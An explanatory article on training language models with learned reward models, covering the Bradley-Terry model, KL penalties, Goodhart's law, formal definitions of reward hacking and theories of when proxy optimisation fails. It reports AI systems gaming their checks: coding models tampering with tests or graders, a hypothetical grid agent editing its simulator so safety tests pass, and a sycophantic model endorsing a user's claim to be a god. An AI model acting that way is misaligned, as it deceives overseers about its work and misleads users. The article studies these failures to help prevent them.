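# Training language models on a learned proxy for human preferences: when the reward can be trusted

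## What a learned reward is and how a model is trained on it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models that have already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. People compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict which response they will choose. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly, with the score standing in for what people want.

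### Why the reward has to be learned

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trying things and receiving a score. In chess, the rules determine the score, but nobody has a formula for how helpful or honest an answer is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in training a robot to scramble an egg. A designer can write a simple function of the robot's sensors that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often maximise the function without doing what the designer intended.

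A person can recognise a well-scrambled egg but can't watch every attempt a robot makes while learning to scramble one, since training may take thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a reward function to a small number of human judgments and used that function to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. The judges watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

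The case for comparisons is at least as strong for text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that politeness, tone and harmlessness rarely have a single correct form that a model could copy. In their example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One replied "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person chose the second answer. The record does not include the reason, so a network fitted to this pair alone could learn to reward the correct name, the advice or the greater length.

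### From demonstrations to a reward model

The standard pipeline still has the same basic structure that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They began with supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them on about 13,000 prompts. This step produces the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for acting. For a language model, it is the probability that the model gives to each possible response to a prompt.

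Next, contractors compared responses to 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine responses at a time because a ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one sitting yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. To make the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters and replaced the final layer, which turns its internal state into words, with one that outputs a single number.

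Fitting that number to the comparisons requires a rule that connects scores to choices. Contractors in the project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the rule has to deal in probabilities. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

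Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this rule to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over the recorded choices. A pair that the network ranks correctly with a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.31, and one that it ranks wrongly by the same gap has a loss of 1.31, so confident mistakes add the most to the average.

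Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

The formula also rests on assumptions about people, some of which are false. It implies that errors of judgment vanish as the gap between two responses grows, but real judges sometimes click the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random. The formula also ranks all responses to a prompt on a single scale from worse to better. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that human preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A when a different quality decides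 each comparison. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce such a cycle, or represent two groups of judges who want different things.

### Training against the score

In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores each one. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for this step, with no human labels. The algorithm has usually been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the language model can change in one update. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

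The score that training maximises is the proxy reward. Developers seldom maximise it alone, because a policy free to go anywhere may, as Liu and colleagues put it, exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. They subtract a charge for moving away from the base policy:

objective = expected proxy reward − λ × KL divergence from the base policy

The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over responses sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The weight λ, which many papers write as β, sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each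 nat of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Write p₀(y) for the base policy's probability of response y, and r(y) for its score. The best possible policy is

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the base probability of every response, multiply it by exp(reward/λ), and renormalise. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in an appendix, takes a few lines. Substitute the definition of q into the objective, and for any policy p the objective becomes λ log Z − λ × KL(p from q). The first term is the same for every p. The second is never positive, and reaches zero only when p equals q, so q is the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the result as an update of beliefs, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

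Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model, and PPO only approaches the solution. But the formula shows what λ does. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, A and B. The base policy writes A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 2.

| λ | Probability of B at the optimum | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
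| very large | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

Lowering λ reduces the penalty for moving away from the base policy, so differences in score can override the base policy's probabilities. As λ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response. Raheja and Pochhi discuss this limit as preference collapse, since it leaves no probability for responses that a minority of judges preferred. If the base policy gives a response zero probability, the trained policy does too for any λ above zero, however well the response would score.

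The exponential has the same effect whether the reward model's score is right or wrong. If B should have scored 0 and received its 2 by mistake, every figure in the table would be the same. At λ = 0.1, overestimating a response's reward by one point multiplies its odds relative to the other responses by about 22,000.

### Two other ways to use the comparisons

Best-of-n needs a reward model but no further training. The base policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The selected responses follow a new distribution, and for years researchers computed its KL divergence from the base policy as log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is in general only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally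 likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is nearly exact for long free-form answers, where a model hardly ever writes the same thing twice in n tries.

The limit is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000, so generating about sixty times as many drafts raises it by roughly four nats. Best-of-n therefore stays close to the original model. Beirami and colleagues also proved that, when the reward model is the judge, the chosen draft beats a single ordinary draft at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16.

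Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. If the best policy is the base policy reweighted by the reward, then a response's reward equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the base policy, plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so their method uses the scaled log ratios as scores in the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model.

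### True, gold and proxy reward

The true reward is how good a response really is, judged by the values that the training is meant to serve. It can't be measured directly, so training maximises a proxy reward instead. The proxy is a network's estimate of the true reward, learned from a limited number of choices by a limited number of people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have aligned it to "human values" more broadly.

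Measuring the gap between the proxy and human preferences with fresh human judgments at every stage of training is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. They treated the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the ground truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The large model's scores are called the gold reward. Because the gold reward takes little compute, they could track it alongside the proxy reward throughout optimisation. The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, and optimising past the gold reward's peak is called overoptimisation.

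A gold reward shows where the proxy departs from its labels, but not where the labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as though it were grasping a ball. The judges' choices were themselves wrong, so a proxy that reproduced them perfectly would have been wrong too.

*Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes an update to OpenAI's widely used model GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, whose training included a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update did well in offline tests and trial users preferred it, though some expert testers thought it "felt off". It endorsed almost anything, including one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after its release. Lambert distinguishes this kind of failure, called overoptimisation, from overfitting,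 in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised model can keep scoring well on new prompts, because the fault is in the measure used to score it.

### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered the problem first. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This slogan does little to explain why the measure fails. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that require different remedies.

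*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Whoever picks the highest score picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors: the best-scoring of sixteen drafts is probably good, and probably also one that the reward model overrated. If true quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain, namely the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus that of the error. With equal variances, a draft that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. This is disappointing but harmless, because more proxy still means more quality. (It depends on the shape of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough, proxy and goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.)

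*Extremal* Goodhart is a failure outside the range of the data. Among the answers that judges compared, longer ones were usually better, so the reward model scores longer answers higher, and the policy learns to write answers far longer than any the judges saw. Gao and colleagues observed such answers in related experiments and suspect that this mechanism is the main reason gold reward eventually falls.

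In the *causal* form, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but the correlation breaks when a policy acts to raise the proxy. Well-informed answers tend to be longer because they contain more information, but a policy that learns to pad its answers can raise its score without adding any. This resembles the extremal case, except that padding fails even at ordinary lengths. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the causal form requires an intervention, which suggests that it should be a bigger problem for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. The longest of sixteen ordinary drafts may well be the most informative, while a policy in training can learn to produce length directly.

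*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant tell a possibly legendary story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The language-model equivalent is a coding model that is rewarded for passing tests and tampers with them. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not apply to stronger models. Lambert now describes models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

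A developer who sees the proxy reward rise during training can't tell from the curve which of these mechanisms, if any, is at work. What must be true for a higher proxy reward to mean that the model's outputs better match what people want?

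## When raising the proxy also raises the true reward

Whether raising the proxy also raises the true reward depends on how much a higher proxy score has to guarantee. To compare the options, suppose a base policy has three ways of answering a prompt: a full answer, a thin but correct answer and, rarely, a fluent but made-up answer, here called the bluff. The reward model correctly scores the full answer above the thin one, but it scores the bluff too high.

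| Response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Thin answer | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Bluff | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Over the responses that the base policy writes, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.48. The exact solution for training with a KL penalty gives these results as the penalty weight λ falls:

| λ | Full answer | Thin answer | Bluff | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
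| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.608 | 0.737 |
| 0.4 | 59% | 36% | 5% | 0.644 | 0.752 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 32% | 7% | 0.657 | 0.751 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 24% | 12% | 0.688 | 0.734 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 7% | 42% | 0.812 | 0.544 |

The mean proxy reward rises in every row. The mean true reward peaks near λ = 0.4, falls below its starting value by λ = 0.2, and then drops sharply. Whether this proxy counts as reliable depends on the standard of reliability.

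### Strict and lenient standards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the strictest standard. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The invented proxy fails this standard because moving one percentage point of probability from the thin answer to the bluff raises the mean proxy reward by 0.005 and lowers the mean true reward by 0.005.

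A proxy can sometimes safely leave out things that the true reward counts. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, then switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have those two cleaned.

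That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. One plan might be to clean only the attic, and another to clean the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. Even the better of the two proxies scores the first plan higher, by 1 to 0.9, while the owner prefers the second, by 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when all policies are allowed, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This result applies to language models because they sample their responses.

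*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the work on the Alignment Forum, sketches why two rewards that never disagree must rank all policies alike. Two rewards disagree if one policy beats another on one reward and loses to it on the other. If that never happens, one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. These two policies can be mixed by tossing a weighted coin before each response to choose between them. As the weight on the best policy goes from 0 to 1, both rewards rise smoothly from their minimum to their maximum. For any other policy, one mixture matches its true reward and one matches its proxy reward. If those mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so both rewards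 rank the policies in the same order.

Staying near the base policy doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies sufficiently close to a given one. A KL penalty therefore can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable. Non-trivial unhackable proxies exist for any finite list of policies, but according to the summary this is unlikely to be useful, since the proxy can be the true reward with a tiny perturbation.

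Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may be better treated as aids to training than as specifications to optimise. They also acknowledge that their definition is conservative, since a proxy fails it if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if no training run would produce those policies.

A developer might accept a weaker standard, that the two rewards rise together at every step of a particular training run. The invented proxy meets this standard down to about λ = 0.4. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern up to the point where the gold reward peaked. But whether a proxy meets the standard depends on the run as well as the reward, so a longer run or a better optimiser can make it fail. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot for which stronger optimisation found a cartwheeling gait that went so far beyond earlier results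 that it broke the simulator. They chose their strict definition partly because nobody can predict which policies training will find.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a still weaker requirement, that the trained model earn at least as much true reward as the base policy. It counts a reward as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over what the base policy does. This rules out the exact opposite of the true reward, which also gives bad results when optimised but was never a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition needs this threshold because a mediocre result isn't necessarily a hacked one.

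Their traffic simulation shows why the base policy matters. Among ordinary human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. A policy trained to maximise average speed made its cars block the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely, which almost never happens with human drivers.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one used by Skalse and colleagues. In the invented case, the two weaker standards give different results at λ = 0.3, because the true reward has started to fall but is still above where it began. At λ = 0.2, the trained model fails even the more lenient standard, by 0.003. Passing that standard shows little, since a model can lose nearly all of an earlier improvement and still pass.

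### What decides the change in true reward

For a policy trained to the exact optimum, the outcome has a formula. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that for any prompt

change in mean true reward = Cov(true reward, exp(proxy/λ) / Z)

The covariance is taken over the base policy's responses, and Z is the base policy's average of exp(proxy/λ). Training multiplies each response's base probability by the weight w = exp(proxy/λ)/Z, so the new mean true reward is the base policy's average of w times the true reward. Because the weights average 1, subtracting the old mean leaves the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance of w and the true reward.

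In the invented case at λ = 0.4, the weights are 1.21 for the full answer, 0.73 for the thin one and 2.55 for the bluff. The shift from thin answers to full ones contributes +0.034 to the covariance and the bluff contributes −0.020, for a net gain of about 0.015. At λ = 0.1, the reward model makes the same mistake, but the bluff's weight rises to 21. The two correct answers contribute +0.061 and the bluff −0.254, so the mean true reward falls by 0.193.

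When λ is large, exp(proxy/λ) is close to 1 + proxy/λ, and the formula reduces to

change in mean true reward ≈ Cov(true reward, proxy reward) / λ

Under weak optimisation, any proxy that has positive covariance with the true reward improves the model. In the invented case, the covariance is 0.0096, which predicts a gain of 0.0024 at λ = 4. The exact gain is 0.0023. The covariance weights each response by how often the base policy writes it, so a response that appears 2% of the time can't do much damage.

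As λ shrinks, the highest-scoring responses increasingly determine the covariance, even if they were originally rare. Eventually, how well the proxy ranks the other responses no longer matters. Training on a reward model that ranks 98% of a language model's output correctly can therefore still make the language model much worse.

The same formula explains why a rising training curve is so uninformative: the proxy goes up whether or not the true reward does. If the proxy replaces the true reward in the formula, the covariance cannot be negative, because exp(proxy/λ) increases with the proxy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the proxy gain always equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the base and trained policies.

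They also compare training on the proxy with training on the true reward at the same λ. What drives the two apart is the exponential of the proxy's error divided by λ, which is why they describe reward hacking as growing exponentially in the error and in 1/λ. In the invented case, training on the true reward would reach 0.801 at λ = 0.4 and 0.886 at λ = 0.1. The proxy falls short of these by 0.05 and 0.34. The exponential describes how fast the weight on a mistake grows, and the loss itself has a ceiling if true rewards do: here it can never exceed 0.8, the difference between the best and worst responses. (Averaging several reward models helps only with errors that they don't share.)

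These results hold for the ideal solution, which real training only partly reaches. In experiments on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the best possible proxy gain for a given KL divergence, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short of it. The identity describes the optimum of the penalised objective, so an imperfect optimiser may stop before the true reward falls, or may reach that point by a different path. A developer with a gold reward can still estimate the covariance before training, using samples from the base policy.

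### A guarantee from correlation

The identity requires the true reward of every response that matters. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a weaker statement that needs only a summary of it. Write ρ for the correlation between proxy and true reward over the base policy's responses, and σ for the standard deviation of each reward over those responses. Then

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²) ]

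This holds however the policy was trained, as long as every response it can produce has nonzero probability under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the ratio of each response's trained probability to its base probability, minus 1.

The inequality guarantees a gain in true reward only to the extent that the proxy gain exceeds a penalty for moving the policy. In the invented case at λ = 0.4, the proxy gain is 0.31 standard deviations, χ² is 0.104, and the penalty is 0.28. Dividing the remaining 0.03 by ρ and converting back into units of true reward gives a guaranteed gain of about 0.011. The actual gain is 0.015. At λ = 0.1, the proxy gain has grown to 1.79 standard deviations, but χ² is 8.3 and the penalty is 2.53. The right-hand side is negative,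 so the theorem guarantees no gain, and the true reward has in fact collapsed.

This suggests training the policy to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ_proxy × √(1 − ρ²) × √χ². The base policy has no gain and no penalty, so its bound is zero. The policy that maximises this objective therefore has a bound of at least zero, and by the theorem it can't be worse than the base policy. A proxy with a higher ρ needs a smaller penalty, but raising ρ from 0.48 to 0.9 only halves the penalty.

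The penalty here uses χ², although nearly everyone uses KL divergence, because χ² grows with the probability ratio itself and KL grows only with its logarithm. A response that training has made 20 times more likely enters the KL average as 3.0 and the χ² average as 19. At 200 times more likely, it enters as 5.3 and 199. A policy under a KL penalty can therefore make a very rare response much more likely while the penalty barely rises, and a correlation measured over ordinary output is least informative about the reward model on very rare responses. In the invented case, going from λ = 0.4 to λ = 0.1 multiplies the KL divergence by 25 and χ² by 80.

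Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a language model, with a large reward model as the gold reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They trained with five random seeds per setting and reported the median gold reward at the best penalty strength.

| Training | Gold reward |
| --- | --- |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| None (base policy) | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward with no penalty | 9.16 |

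Using either penalty mattered far more than which one was used. Without a penalty, the model lost 7.2 points. χ² beat KL by 0.13, less than the spread of 0.27 between seeds under the KL penalty, so this experiment gives only weak evidence that χ² is better for language models. The χ² runs varied less, with a spread of 0.07. The researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the gold reward, which a developer can't do with the true reward. They didn't train on the gold reward directly for comparison because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

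Laidlaw and colleagues' other experiments are more relevant to agents, which act over many steps. When a model writes a single response, penalising changes in its actions is equivalent to penalising changes in where those actions lead. Over many steps, the two penalties can have different effects. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy prioritised saving money over the patient's health, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The base policy's true reward, in thousands, was −72.6. Training with a χ² penalty on actions lowered it to −74.8, while a χ² penalty on the combinations of states and actions that the policy reached raised it to −47.6. Training with no penalty lowered it to −599. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on actions alone fail to guarantee an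 improvement in general. Language models that use tools or hold long conversations increasingly act over many steps too.

### When nobody knows the correlation

The theorem is hard to apply because it depends on ρ, the proxy's correlation with a true reward that nobody observes. A developer can measure the proxy's correlation with a gold reward instead, but the guarantee then covers only the gold reward.

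Sampling can also hide the proxy's errors. In the invented case, a sample of 50 responses from the base policy has a 36% chance of containing no bluffs. It would then contain only full and thin answers, which the proxy ranks correctly, so the measured correlation would be 1 and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

Even the exact correlation between the proxy and the true reward doesn't determine whether strong optimisation will work. Suppose the true rewards were 0.71 for the full answer, 0.71 for the thin one and 1.96 for the bluff, so that the "bluff" was actually a rare, excellent answer. The mean true reward, its spread and its correlation with the proxy would all be the same as before, but strong optimisation of the proxy would now greatly raise the true reward.

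Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, respond by preparing for the worst of them. They consider every true reward with a given correlation to the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. In effect, an adversary looks at the policy and then chooses the true reward. Its best choice has a simple form: mark down the responses whose probability has grown by more than their proxy score accounts for. With g for the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst case is

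worst true gain / σ_true = ρ × g − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

Raising the proxy by g requires a χ² of at least g², and the formula now penalizes only the χ² beyond that minimum. In the invented case, it gives +0.015 at λ = 0.4 and −0.193 at λ = 0.1, which exactly match the changes in true reward. The inequality of Laidlaw and colleagues would allow a loss of 0.263 at λ = 0.1. The formula's match is exact because the case has only three responses, so only two possible true rewards fit the summary figures, and the actual one is the worse of the two.

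For responses that the base policy never produces, the correlation does not limit how low the adversary can set the true reward. The method therefore depends on recognising such responses. Liu, Sun and Zheng estimate the probability ratios with a second network, trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. They found that earlier code for the χ² method had undertrained this network, so policies still reached states that the base policy rarely or never visited. Training the network more thoroughly improved the χ² method too.

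Across five environments, including a language model with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward, their policies had the best worst-case returns and stayed competitive on true reward. The worst-case result is almost guaranteed, since the method maximises worst-case return. For a fairer test, the researchers drew 1,000 plausible true rewards at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic simulations. Their method had higher average returns and less variation than the older one over a wide range of levels.

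None of this determines ρ, and Liu, Sun and Zheng say there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. That value was 0.4 for the language model and ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 elsewhere. A low ρ makes the policy more cautious but ignores much of the information in the proxy. Assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features narrows the adversary's options, but policies trained this way did worse when the true reward depended on features that had been left out.

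### The argument that strong optimisation ends in catastrophe

So far, the worst outcome has been a model that does worse than it did before training. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent optimising a fixed proxy will tend to do much worse than that. They consider rewards that depend only on what happens in the world, regardless of how the agent brought it about. They include reward models fitted to human choices when those models score whole histories of what an agent observes.

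They define catastrophe using two reference points. One is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or what people want, such as a robot run by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The other is an extremely capable agent maximising a random reward, which rearranges the world for an arbitrary goal. Catastrophe means falling below a safety threshold set between the two, so under this definition an agent has to be capable to cause one.

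One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but Marklund and colleagues claim that the list of possible tricks is too long for anyone to write out in advance.

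Their main theorem puts a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is roughly the number of bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, scaled by the safety threshold. (Formally, D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one set by the safety threshold and the other by how well an agent does when it optimises a random reward.) The reasoning is that the agent takes the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. If it can reach only one outcome in a million, it will typically pass over about a million higher-ranked outcomes first. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be reachable, so all those higher-ranked outcomes have to be safe.

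The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn anything about one outcome from how good another is. It also assumes that what people value is independent of what the environment makes possible, and that the agent finds the exact best policy for the proxy. The independence of rewards is hard to accept for a learned reward model, because its purpose is to use people's comparisons of some responses to score responses they never saw. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups and the agent generalises perfectly within a group but not between groups. They argue that similar outcomes will be about equally attainable, so grouping them barely changes a.

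The bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for optimising a random reward, and a one-in-a-million chance of attaining any given outcome, D is 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits. One choice between two responses carries at most one bit about the true reward, so meeting the bound would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is expensive but feasible. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure of millions or billions of terabytes by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. But D measures the information needed to pick out any safe history, which can be far less than the information needed to write out a particular one in full. If safe histories are common, the designer needs much less information.

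The theorem therefore strongly supports the claim that proxies need more information as agents gain more ways to act, but it gives weaker support to the claim that no achievable amount of information would be enough.

Even a proxy with little information can raise the true reward if optimisation is limited. Marklund and colleagues prove this in a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which adds a KL penalty for moving away from the harmless, ignorant policies. For any limit on the proxy's information, however small, some proxy within that limit and some strength of optimisation together improve on the starting point, provided that some of the ignorant policies are better than others. This agrees with the covariance identity, by which weak optimisation needs only a proxy that is positively correlated with the true reward. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a safe setting or estimate the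 improvement, and limiting optimisation also limits how useful the agent can be.

Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the argument applies to language models as companies now deploy them, which is with training stopped early and the parameters then frozen. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything in use, though it may behave as if it were. They also see promise in updating the proxy as the agent acts, since their theorems cover only a proxy fixed in advance.

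### Many requirements in place of one score

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose abandoning the single score. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard theory of when success on sampled examples carries over to new examples. Their version, Aligned-PAC, covers when success on sampled *requirements* carries over to new ones. Each requirement is a small proxy with a loss measure, a set of situations in which to apply it, and a threshold below which the loss is acceptable. The aim is to minimise the chance that a randomly drawn requirement is violated.

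The thresholds stop a model from offsetting a failure on one requirement by exceeding another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example is a self-driving system trained to imitate human drivers. A small improvement in predicting where people position themselves on a wide road can outweigh, in the average, a serious failure in a rare emergency. With separate requirements, improving lane positioning beyond its threshold doesn't help, and the emergency counts in full however rare it is. In the invented case, if at most 10% of responses could be bluffs, the model would pass at λ = 0.4 and fail at λ = 0.2, where the mean true reward has fallen by only 0.003.

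Under the proposal, a developer can also test the finished model on requirements kept out of training. Suppose the developer wants to detect any model that misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, on a scale where losses run from 0 to 1. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem, 120 fresh requirements with 35 examples each are enough, because a model that bad has at most a 5% chance of passing all of them. The theorem holds however the model was trained, as long as the model is fixed before the test. A developer who adjusts the model after seeing the results needs new requirements. Estimating the gap between the model's performance on training and held-out requirements takes more requirements than certifying that violations are rare. The number grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case.

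The results on training are less complete. The algorithm repeatedly trains a model on a weighted mix of requirements, puts more weight on those the model fails, and returns a random choice among all the models it has trained. The result provably meets every training requirement if some single model could meet them all by a margin, and if each round of training comes close enough to the best possible result. For 100 requirements, 95% confidence and an effective margin of 0.1, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds, each of which trains a model. The guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. It is not yet known how many requirements training must include for a model to do well on the rest.

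Marklund and colleagues' theorems apply when judgments about some outcomes don't help predict judgments about others. Meeting a thousand requirements would then be little evidence that a model meets the next one, and a model trained this way should fail the held-out test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that human intentions have more structure than that, and their test can check this assumption for one model at a time.

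Raising the proxy can raise the true reward only for the kinds of requirement that someone thought to include. A thousand near-duplicate requirements can leave a whole side of the task unexamined. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI system write the requirements, but warn that it may share blind spots with the model under test.

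## Collecting human judgments, and how they differ from human values

Most developers rely on people's judgments of responses instead of written requirements. Even a reward model that predicted every judgment correctly would have learned only what certain people chose, given the instructions, information and time they had for the labelling task.

### What the labelling task decides

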